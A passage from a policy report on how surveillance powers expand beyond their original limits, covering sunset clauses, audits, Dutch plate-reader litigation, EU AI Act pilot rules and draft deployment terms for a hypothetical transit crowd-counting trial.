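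Many renewals have not provided much accountability either. PSA Parliaments' *Sunset Clauses in Anti-Terrorism Laws* (2016), also by Blackbourn, describes how the House of Commons renewed powers to restrict the movements and contacts of terrorism suspects. A committee considered the renewal order for 32 minutes, and the full house approved it without debate. The government published its statistics an hour and a half before the committee met, and gave members no information on whether the powers worked. In 2006, only 13 members of parliament attended the first debate on renewing an earlier set of powers. The House of Lords took more interest, and in 2010 rejected a motion against renewal by only 57 votes to 49.

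Canada did let some powers lapse. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it introduced preventive arrest, and hearings at which a judge could question people who might know about a terrorist offence. These powers would end unless both houses of parliament voted to extend them. Prospect's *Coronavirus and parliament* (2020) recounts how, in February 2007, the opposition parties defeated the government's motion to extend them. The Liberals, who had been in office when the law passed, voted against the motion.

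The expiry clause ended the Canadian powers because the government needed a new majority to extend them and could not find one, not because of better evidence. Roach (2007) points out in *Better Late Than Never?* that parliament held the debate without the full review of the law that committees of both houses were supposed to provide. By October 2007, according to the Library of Parliament, senators were considering a bill to restore the powers. A later act, summarised by the Parliament of Canada, provided for them again with a new expiry clause.

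The Dutch government could extend its plate-reader law by decree, without a new act. It laid a draft decree before both houses in November 2021, discussed it with them, and extended the law from 1 January 2022. Rechtbank Den Haag notes that this made the power permanent. The extension was lawful, but the expiry date was a much weaker limit than Canada's because the government could override it without first winning a vote. This report grades the Dutch sunset clause as loosened by law.

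Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022), in *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny*, argue that a sunset clause protects people only if legislators draft it well and combine it with a substantive review. They also say these clauses help governments pass contentious laws, because opponents accept a temporary measure more readily than a permanent one. If renewal then becomes routine, the clause may leave more surveillance in place than an open debate over a permanent law would have. We cannot know whether this happened in France, but the Constitutional Council relied on the experiment's fixed end when it approved the first law.

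Lauenroth (2025), in *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, takes a more favourable view of section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which allows surveillance of foreigners abroad with the help of American communications companies. Lauenroth argues that its repeated renewals show how expiry dates improve deliberation. Members of Congress can demand changes in return for their votes, so an expiry date may have this effect even if the power never ends, but it should not be counted on to end the power.

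### Audits that outsiders can read

San Diego's police quickly found the outside searches through their own audit but were slow to disclose them. In Washington state, corrections came quickly because outside researchers could read Flock's logs.

The Dutch police were supposed to arrange a privacy audit every year but missed the one for 2019 because it was unclear which unit should commission it. The audit for 2020 found that nobody actively monitored the search logs or regularly reviewed who should still have access. WODC found no sign of unauthorised searches, but without monitoring, the police were unlikely to notice any quickly. The two outside supervisors, the data protection authority and the justice inspectorate, had not specifically inspected the scheme and had received no warnings about it.

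The accounting firm KPMG examined the privacy controls for 2021 and could not obtain reasonable assurance that they met their objectives. It gave an adverse opinion on 31 May 2022, five months after the power had become permanent, and another in October 2023. Neither opinion stopped the searches. An audit can limit a programme only if someone outside the organisation reads it and has some way to act on a bad result.

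Dutch law also required the police to publish their reasons for choosing each camera location. They wrote the reasons down but did not publish them, so outsiders had little chance to challenge a location. Privacy First suggests this may have helped the network grow. That is plausible but hard to prove, because the police might have added the same cameras even if they had published their reasons.

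### Evaluations and the burden of proof

WODC interviewed 124 people and examined 20 investigations in detail. It found that stored plate data often provided leads, played a limited role as evidence in court, and sometimes led directly to suspects whom the police would otherwise have struggled to identify. It could not determine whether the scheme saved police time overall. Investigators made 1,119 requests in 2019 and 2,102 in 2020. At 5 million recorded passages a day, the 2020 total is roughly one request per 870,000 passages, although one request can cover many vehicles.

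The choice of investigations may have made the scheme look more useful than it was. According to Privacy First, the police supplied six of the 14 cases in the first round of research, including one in which the data had been very valuable. Detailed cases can show how plate data help an investigation, but not how often, because the police chose part of the sample.

The government extended the law, and in May 2024 Rechtbank Den Haag read the same evaluation as proof that the scheme made an essential contribution to solving crime. The appeal court disagreed in an interim judgment on 29 September 2026. It found the state's examples "mainly anecdotal" and ruled that success in "some cases" could not by itself justify collection on this scale, according to Privacy First's *Hof Den Haag betwijfelt rechtmatigheid ANPR-cameratoezicht* (2026).

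The court asked the state for figures that an evaluation could have collected from the start:

- how many cases the data had helped to solve, and of what type;
- how far that help depended on storing records before there was any suspicion;
- how often investigators needed records older than 7, 10 or 14 days;
- whether a less intrusive version would work nearly as well.

The appeal court had already ruled that a court or another independent body must approve searches in advance, because a prosecutor is too closely involved in the investigation. It had also ruled that an independent body must review the choice of camera locations. Dagblad010's *Hof vraagt Staat om uitleg over kentekenherkenning* (2026), a news agency report, gave 13 October as the expected date of the final ruling. That seems early, given that the state still had to supply its figures, and no final ruling is known to have followed.

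The Dutch government and the French parliament each continued a scheme after an evaluation failed to establish whether the scheme was worthwhile. The Hague appeal court instead required the state to prove its case, so uncertainty counted against the state. An evaluation is therefore a much stronger limit when someone with the power to stop the scheme treats an inconclusive result as a reason to stop it.

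A permanent reviewer could improve the evidence. John Ip, a law professor who studies counterterrorism, wants New Zealand to appoint an independent watchdog for its laws on the subject, as Britain, Australia and Ireland have done. The University of Auckland's *Counterterrorism watchdog needed* (2025) links the proposal to the powers the country has added since the Christchurch mosque attacks of 2019.

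British and Australian experience suggests that a reviewer will not be enough. Britain had a reviewer when its parliament rushed through the 2016 renewal. In Australia, a monitor was due to report before a decision on special questioning and detention powers, but AUSPUBLAW's *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security* (2016) predicted that politics would almost certainly decide the matter. A reviewer's report would still give opponents better arguments than they had in the 32-minute British committee meeting.

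### Repeated votes by elected bodies

San Diego's council used its annual review to end the plate-reader programme, but only at the second opportunity. If the authorisation had expired each year, the result in December 2025 would have been the same, because the readers' supporters had a majority. By October 2026, however, opponents had five votes, which would have been enough to refuse renewal without a sixth to overcome a veto.

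The city's first streetlight system shows why a vote also needs publicity. Williams (2021) notes in *Whose Streets?* that San Diego had published the sensors' capabilities and an agreement on sharing data with the police. Residents still did not expect the police to use the cameras on protesters, as they did during the 2020 Black Lives Matter demonstrations. After press coverage and a local campaign, the council withheld funding and the mayor ordered the cameras off. The council unanimously approved a surveillance ordinance in a first vote that November, but did not pass the final version until 2022.

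Local ordinances differ in what they make the police disclose. San Diego's allowed surveillance but required the police to report on it, which gave its council more information than Alameda's had. Alameda banned face recognition, but its council did not know about its officers' Clearview accounts. Two Californian cities are too few to show that reporting duties usually matter more than bans, particularly as San Diego's police left the most awkward incident out of their report.

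Regular votes can also become a formality. In January 2026, the Dutch lower house extended a law on five criminal procedure pilots without a debate, according to Officiële bekendmakingen, the government's publication service. The evaluations had been available for more than a year. The extension may have been uncontroversial because the pilots were meant to provide experience for a new criminal procedure code, but a vote without debate puts little pressure on anyone to explain what the pilots achieved.

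The interests of the officials who decided also mattered. London's mayor was responsible for the police who wanted the data, while San Diego's council faced residents who feared the cameras. Repeated approval worked as a limit when elected members had information that the police did not control and a political reason to use it.

### The missing quiet successes

Many of these cases are well known because something went wrong. A city that bought traffic sensors, received no police requests and removed them five years later would attract no journalists and probably no researchers. Williams deliberately collected cautionary examples, which show how smart-city projects fail but not how often. The single "held" in the table therefore does not show how often limits hold in general.

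Some failures are missing too. If an official passed on a record by telephone and nobody logged it, the case could not appear here. Military use of AI is especially hard to observe. It is unclear which omission is larger.

This problem rules out any claim about how common scope expansion is and weakens the ranking of limits. The German toll statute is only one success, and German motorists had their own reasons to distrust road charging. Comparisons within a case are less affected. Toll data became harder to obtain after parliament changed the wording, and Western Australia's police kept using check-in data until a statute stopped them. Those findings hold regardless of what happened in cities that nobody studied.

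Researchers could choose cases better by starting from a list of purchases instead of scandals. They could take every city that bought the same streetlight sensors, record what each promised, and count the police requests that officials granted and refused. Refusals would be especially useful to count because they are the clearest sign that a limit is working and rarely make the news.

### Open votes and real benefits

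A legislature may loosen a limit for good reasons. London's 2015 decision followed a public consultation, and the French parliament widened video analysis openly. "Loosened by law" means the original limit did not last, and someone who supports the new policy can fairly regard the change as democratic.

How far this excuses the change depends on how the decision was made. French deputies had an evaluation and argued about its findings, while British MPs in 2016 had little information and held no debate in the full house. People who gave data under the old rule may also have no chance to reconsider, as in Singapore, where the 2021 law covered records that the government had already collected. The argument also doesn't apply where officials bypassed a limit, as in Alameda, where nobody had voted to let officers use Clearview.

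Police access can also be beneficial, and a limit that holds can keep useful evidence from the police, as the German motorway shootings and some of the Dutch investigations suggest. A grade of "held" means that a limit was effective, but someone who values the lost evidence more than the privacy may still think the limit was a mistake.

A narrower rule could preserve some of the benefit. Dutch police and prosecutors thought searching the plate database over shoplifting was disproportionate, although the law allowed it. But restricting searches to the gravest crimes would exclude much of the current use. In partial records covering about a fifth of the investigations, thefts, including street robbery, made up 20.8 per cent, and murder and manslaughter made up 18.6 per cent.

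## Terms for staged AI deployment

Before toll charging began, the Bundestag decided whether police could access the toll data. An organisation that introduces an AI system in stages can make a similar decision before the first stage. It can also do so before each later stage, but the opportunity is weaker.

In a staged deployment, the operator releases a system to a few users or places, measures how it performs, and then extends it. A hospital might try a diagnostic tool on one ward, or a software company might send an update to 1 per cent of its customers. Early mistakes then affect fewer people, and the operator can withdraw the system more easily. A stage gate is a decision point at which the deployment may grow only if it meets conditions written beforehand. Without such conditions, the operator can decide what counts as success after seeing the results.

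### What the usual gates leave out

A medical pilot in Utah reduces physician review in stages. On 5 October 2026, with the state's approval, an AI system from Nolla Health began issuing new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), the system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

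Everyone involved therefore knows in advance when supervision will loosen. The number of patients also determines how much the doctors can learn before then. If n cases produce no serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. A hundred prescriptions without a serious error are compatible with an error rate of about 3 per cent, and 500 with a rate of about 0.6 per cent. Such rates may be acceptable for an acne cream but not for a drug with dangerous side effects. A patient count determines only when to decide, so a complete gate also needs an error rate above which supervision stays as it is.

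The Utah thresholds concern medical supervision and would not settle whether an insurer or the police could later use the patients' records. Gates in other fields usually have the same gap. Engineers can measure errors during a trial but not a detective's future request, and the team that runs the trial seldom has any authority over the police. Someone new can also start using a system without triggering a gate. San Diego's police began using the streetlight cameras without the city adding any sensors, so a gate that applied only when the network grew would not have stopped them.

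Each stage also makes the next one cheaper, because the operator has already paid for equipment, staff training and legal advice, and a second user pays only the extra cost of access. This saving was part of the case for giving London's police access to the road-charging cameras. Stopping becomes harder, because staff come to rely on the system and the operator has to pay to remove it. Approval may also get easier. Utah had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines, which probably made it easier to approve a system that starts a treatment, although the state took both steps openly.

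### What the EU's AI Act says about pilots

The AI Act's main duties apply to high-risk systems. These include many systems used in policing, border control, employment and education, as well as safety components in products such as medical devices. Pilots can fall under an exemption for research, a supervised programme called a regulatory sandbox, or the rules for testing in real-world conditions.

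*Article 2* of the Act exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, but not tests in real-world conditions. This second exemption would cover a laboratory that tries crowd software on recorded video, but not a city that tries it on people in a square. *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny* points out that the boundaries between laboratory and real-world work, and between scientific and commercial aims, are often blurred. Trento's MARVEL project would have been hard to classify, because researchers analysed recordings of real squares while developing a tool to alert the police.

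Article 2 also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, with or without modification. The Act's conditions therefore do not apply to an army that adopts a civilian system exclusively for such a purpose, but they still apply to a police force that uses one to investigate ordinary crime.

In a sandbox, a public authority supervises a company while it develops and tests a new system for a limited time. The two agree on a plan that sets out the objectives, conditions, timeframe and methods. Afterwards the authority writes an exit report, which the company can use as evidence that it complies with the Act, according to *Chapter VI*, and which makes the next stage easier. But the plan covers only the sandbox and does not have to specify who may use the system later.

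The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 59* also lets companies and public bodies use personal data lawfully collected for other purposes to develop, train and test AI in a sandbox, subject to ten conditions. The system must serve a substantial public interest in a listed area, such as public safety, health, transport or public administration. The data must be necessary to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and anonymous or synthetic data must not be an effective substitute. Developers must work in an isolated environment and may not share personal data created in the sandbox outside it. The processing must not lead to decisions that affect the people whose data is used. Developers must delete the data when they leave the sandbox or when the retention period ends.

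For work under the control of police and other law enforcement authorities, Article 59 requires a specific EU or national law as well as the same ten conditions. This is stricter than the GDPR's ordinary rule on reuse. The article also doesn't override laws that restrict data to the purposes they name, so it would not let AI developers use German toll data.

Article 59 has two weaknesses as a limit on later use. It requires developers to delete the personal data, but does not expressly require them to delete a model trained on it. It also requires them to keep the processing logs only while they take part in the sandbox, unless another law provides otherwise, so an outsider who becomes suspicious a year later may find no logs to examine.

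*Article 60* governs tests of high-risk systems outside sandboxes. The developer submits a plan to the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks whether products follow the rules. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, except where national law does not allow approval by silence. A test can last six months. The developer can extend it for another six without new approval by notifying the authority and explaining why. Inspectors can arrive unannounced, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

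People who take part in a test must give informed consent and can withdraw at any time. The police can test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but the test must not harm the people concerned and the police must delete their data afterwards. Tests of many police and border systems are also recorded in a non-public part of the EU database, because a public entry could reveal an investigative method. These exceptions leave outsiders with the least information about the tests most relevant to security use.

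### What the Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI amended these rules in July 2026. It is separate from the proposal to loosen the GDPR, which is still under negotiation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) contains the new text, and the law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, compares the old and new deadlines.

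| Subject | Before | Since the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| National AI sandboxes | due by 2 August 2026 | due by 2 August 2027 |
| Sandbox run by the EU's AI Office | no provision | allowed for certain systems, including some built on general-purpose models |
| Tests under Article 60 | listed high-risk uses, such as policing | also products such as medical devices |
| Tests of AI in machinery, aircraft and some other products | outside Article 60a, which did not exist | member states may allow them under Article 60a |
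| Reuse of data under Article 59 | ten conditions | wording unchanged |
| Main duties for listed high-risk uses | from 2 August 2026 | from 2 December 2027 |
| Main duties for high-risk products | from 2 August 2027 | from 2 August 2028 |

The changes to testing and sandbox access have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*. A developer who starts testing a police system now can therefore test it for a year and finish at about the time the main duties begin. If a supplier puts a system on the market before the duties begin, they apply only once its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A police force that buys such a system in 2027 could use it for well over two years before the system has to comply. The Act's outright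 bans apply throughout.

Under the Act, someone who changes an ordinary AI system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on responsibility for it as its new provider. The Omnibus specifies that the original provider must help by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known failures and giving access for tests, unless it clearly stated that the system must not be turned into a high-risk one. These rules help a new user find out whether the system is safe for the new purpose, but they do not give the people affected by the first deployment a vote on whether the new use should happen.

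Sandboxes may soon become more common in other fields. *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (The Brussels Times, 2026) describes the common principles for regulatory sandboxes that EU member states announced in a recommendation on 4 December 2026. Under the recommendation, countries should keep the administrative burden low. In *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, Divissenko (2026) interprets the Commission's September proposal for the recommendation as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. Since the recommendation is not binding, any terms imposed on later users will have to come from national law or from the bodies that approve and run each pilot.

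### A hypothetical crowd-counting trial

Suppose a transit authority wants to know whether software can count people on its platforms well enough to help staff prevent overcrowding. The authority installs 200 new cameras, separate from its existing security cameras, and runs them day and night. The longer the authority stores the video, the more of it police could obtain through a request.

| Design | Calculation | Stored video |
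|---|---|---|
| 30 days of storage | 200 × 24 × 30 | 144,000 camera-hours |
| One day of storage | 200 × 24 × 1 | 4,800 camera-hours |
| Counting on the device, no stored video | 200 × 24 × 0 | none |

Cutting storage to one day removes almost 97 per cent of the video. This protects passengers from a search through last month's journeys, but does little if detectives ask for the video within hours of a crime. With on-device counting, a processor in each camera counts the people, sends the total to the control room and discards the image. The police can then ask only for the counts, which might show that a platform was nearly empty at midnight but not who was there.

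The authority also loses the ability to go back to the video to find out why the software miscounted. It could still test accuracy without a month of continuous recording, either by sending staff to count passengers by hand or by saving a ten-minute clip from each camera and deleting the clips after a week. The clips would add up to about 33 camera-hours, compared with 144,000 for the full month.

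In the EU, software that only counts people would probably not be high-risk under the AI Act, so the authority would not need approval under Article 60. The GDPR would still apply to images of identifiable passengers, even if the cameras held them only briefly. Neither law would require the authority to decide at the start what to do if the police became interested.

### Draft gates for the trial

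The authority would first set an ordinary performance test that the pilot must pass before it expands. For example, the pilot could grow from 200 cameras to 600 only if the software came within 10 per cent of a hand count in at least 19 of every 20 samples, and if staff had used the counts to prevent crowding. An inconclusive result would count as a failure. The terms below would also apply, and good accuracy would not excuse a breach of them.

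| Term | Draft wording | Cost to the operator | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barred users | No police, border, intelligence or defence body may receive the video, the counts or access to the software. | possible loss of useful evidence and of police funding | courts, if a statute contains the bar |
| Expiry | Counting stops after six months unless the authority's board votes in public to continue. | an early evaluation, and perhaps a gap in service | the board, with a software licence that ends on the same day |
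| Deletion | Cameras store no video. Staff delete test clips and all copies within seven days. | hand counts, and fewer chances to investigate errors | the data protection authority |
| Outside log review | An independent reviewer receives every record of access, settings and updates each month, and publishes the findings. | the reviewer's fee and staff time | the reviewer, if the contract includes a power to suspend the trial |
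| Fresh decision | Any security use needs a separate public vote by the elected body that oversees the authority. | delay, and a public dispute | that body, or a court if officials skip the vote |
| Removal | The authority sets aside the full cost of removal before it installs the first camera. | money it cannot spend elsewhere | the public auditor or the body that funds the trial |

The ban on security users is the hardest term for the authority to enforce by itself. Its policy can stop staff from volunteering data, but can't override a lawful order for evidence. That would take a statute like the German one, and legislators may not want to pass a law for 200 cameras. Until they pass one, the authority should tell passengers that a court or prosecutor could obtain whatever it stores. Storing no video is the better protection in the meantime, because the authority can do that without anyone's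 permission.

The police could object that the ban might keep them from seeing evidence of an assault on a platform. In this example they can still use the station's ordinary security cameras, so they lose only a second source. If the authority ran the counting software on those security cameras instead, the police would already have access to the video. The terms could then restrict only the software and its results, and the table of camera-hours would not measure anything new.

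When the trial expires every six months, the board might renew it because the counts are useful, but that vote should not also give the police access. A separate vote on police access would take the authority some time, but members who want safer platforms would not have to accept a security use to get them. That vote could not authorise a use that a statute forbids, so legislators would have to amend the law first.

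Setting aside money for removal matters because a cancelled pilot often leaves its equipment in place. At an assumed $500 per camera, the authority would reserve $100,000. This makes the trial look more expensive at the start, but the removal cost exists either way. San Diego's supplier is removing its cameras at no charge, and a transit authority could ask for the same promise while suppliers are still competing for the contract.

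These terms could be too much for a small operator. A town that tests the software on two cameras for a weekend hardly needs a monthly reviewer. Its contract could still rule out storing video, set an end date and provide for removal, perhaps in a single page. The reviewer and the separate vote become more worthwhile as the operator adds cameras or begins to store data about individuals.

### New uses through an update or a prompt

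A software update can give an AI system a new use without any change to the equipment, whereas a security camera gains one when someone asks for its recordings or changes the device. Software that counts passengers already has to find each person in the picture. An update could make it compare their clothes from one camera to the next, which would let it follow a single passenger through the network. The supplier could send that update to all 200 cameras overnight. An update could also make the cameras start saving video, and the figure of zero camera-hours would no longer be correct.

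A general-purpose model that interprets images needs no update to go from counting people to tracking one of them. An employee who normally asks it how many people are on platform 2 could ask where the man in the red coat went. The model might refuse, and the developer's use policy might forbid the request, but the authority controls neither of these limits.

The terms for an AI trial should therefore name permitted functions as well as permitted users. The transit authority could allow one output, a count per camera per minute, and have a separate program on the device block everything else. A small model built only for counting would be better than a general one, because the reviewer could examine it more thoroughly. Testing a general model on a hundred prompts can't show that it would refuse another. If the authority uses a general model, it should set the prompts in advance and log any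 change to them.

Updates also need approval before installation. The reviewer could test each new version on staged video of volunteers to see whether it can follow a person between cameras. This would delay improvements and add to the cost. Urgent security fixes could be installed immediately and reviewed within a week, since leaving a known flaw open would also put passengers at risk. The authority could enforce the rule by making the cameras accept only versions signed with its digital key. A contract clause would be cheaper, but the supplier could break it without the authority noticing.

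A supplier that trained its model on the test clips could sell the improved version to a police force elsewhere, even after staff had deleted the clips. The contract could forbid this or require the supplier to destroy the trained version, but the supplier might then charge more, and the authority would struggle to prove that no copy survived. A ban on any training with station video would be easier to check, although it may leave the software less accurate in poor light or on unusual platforms.

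Software has some advantages for oversight. The system can log every prompt, whereas a guard who watches a screen leaves no record of whom they followed. The authority can also switch off the counting on all 200 cameras in minutes, but someone with the right access could switch it back on just as fast. The expiry term should therefore cancel the supplier's access as well as the licence, and the authority still needs the money to take the cameras down.
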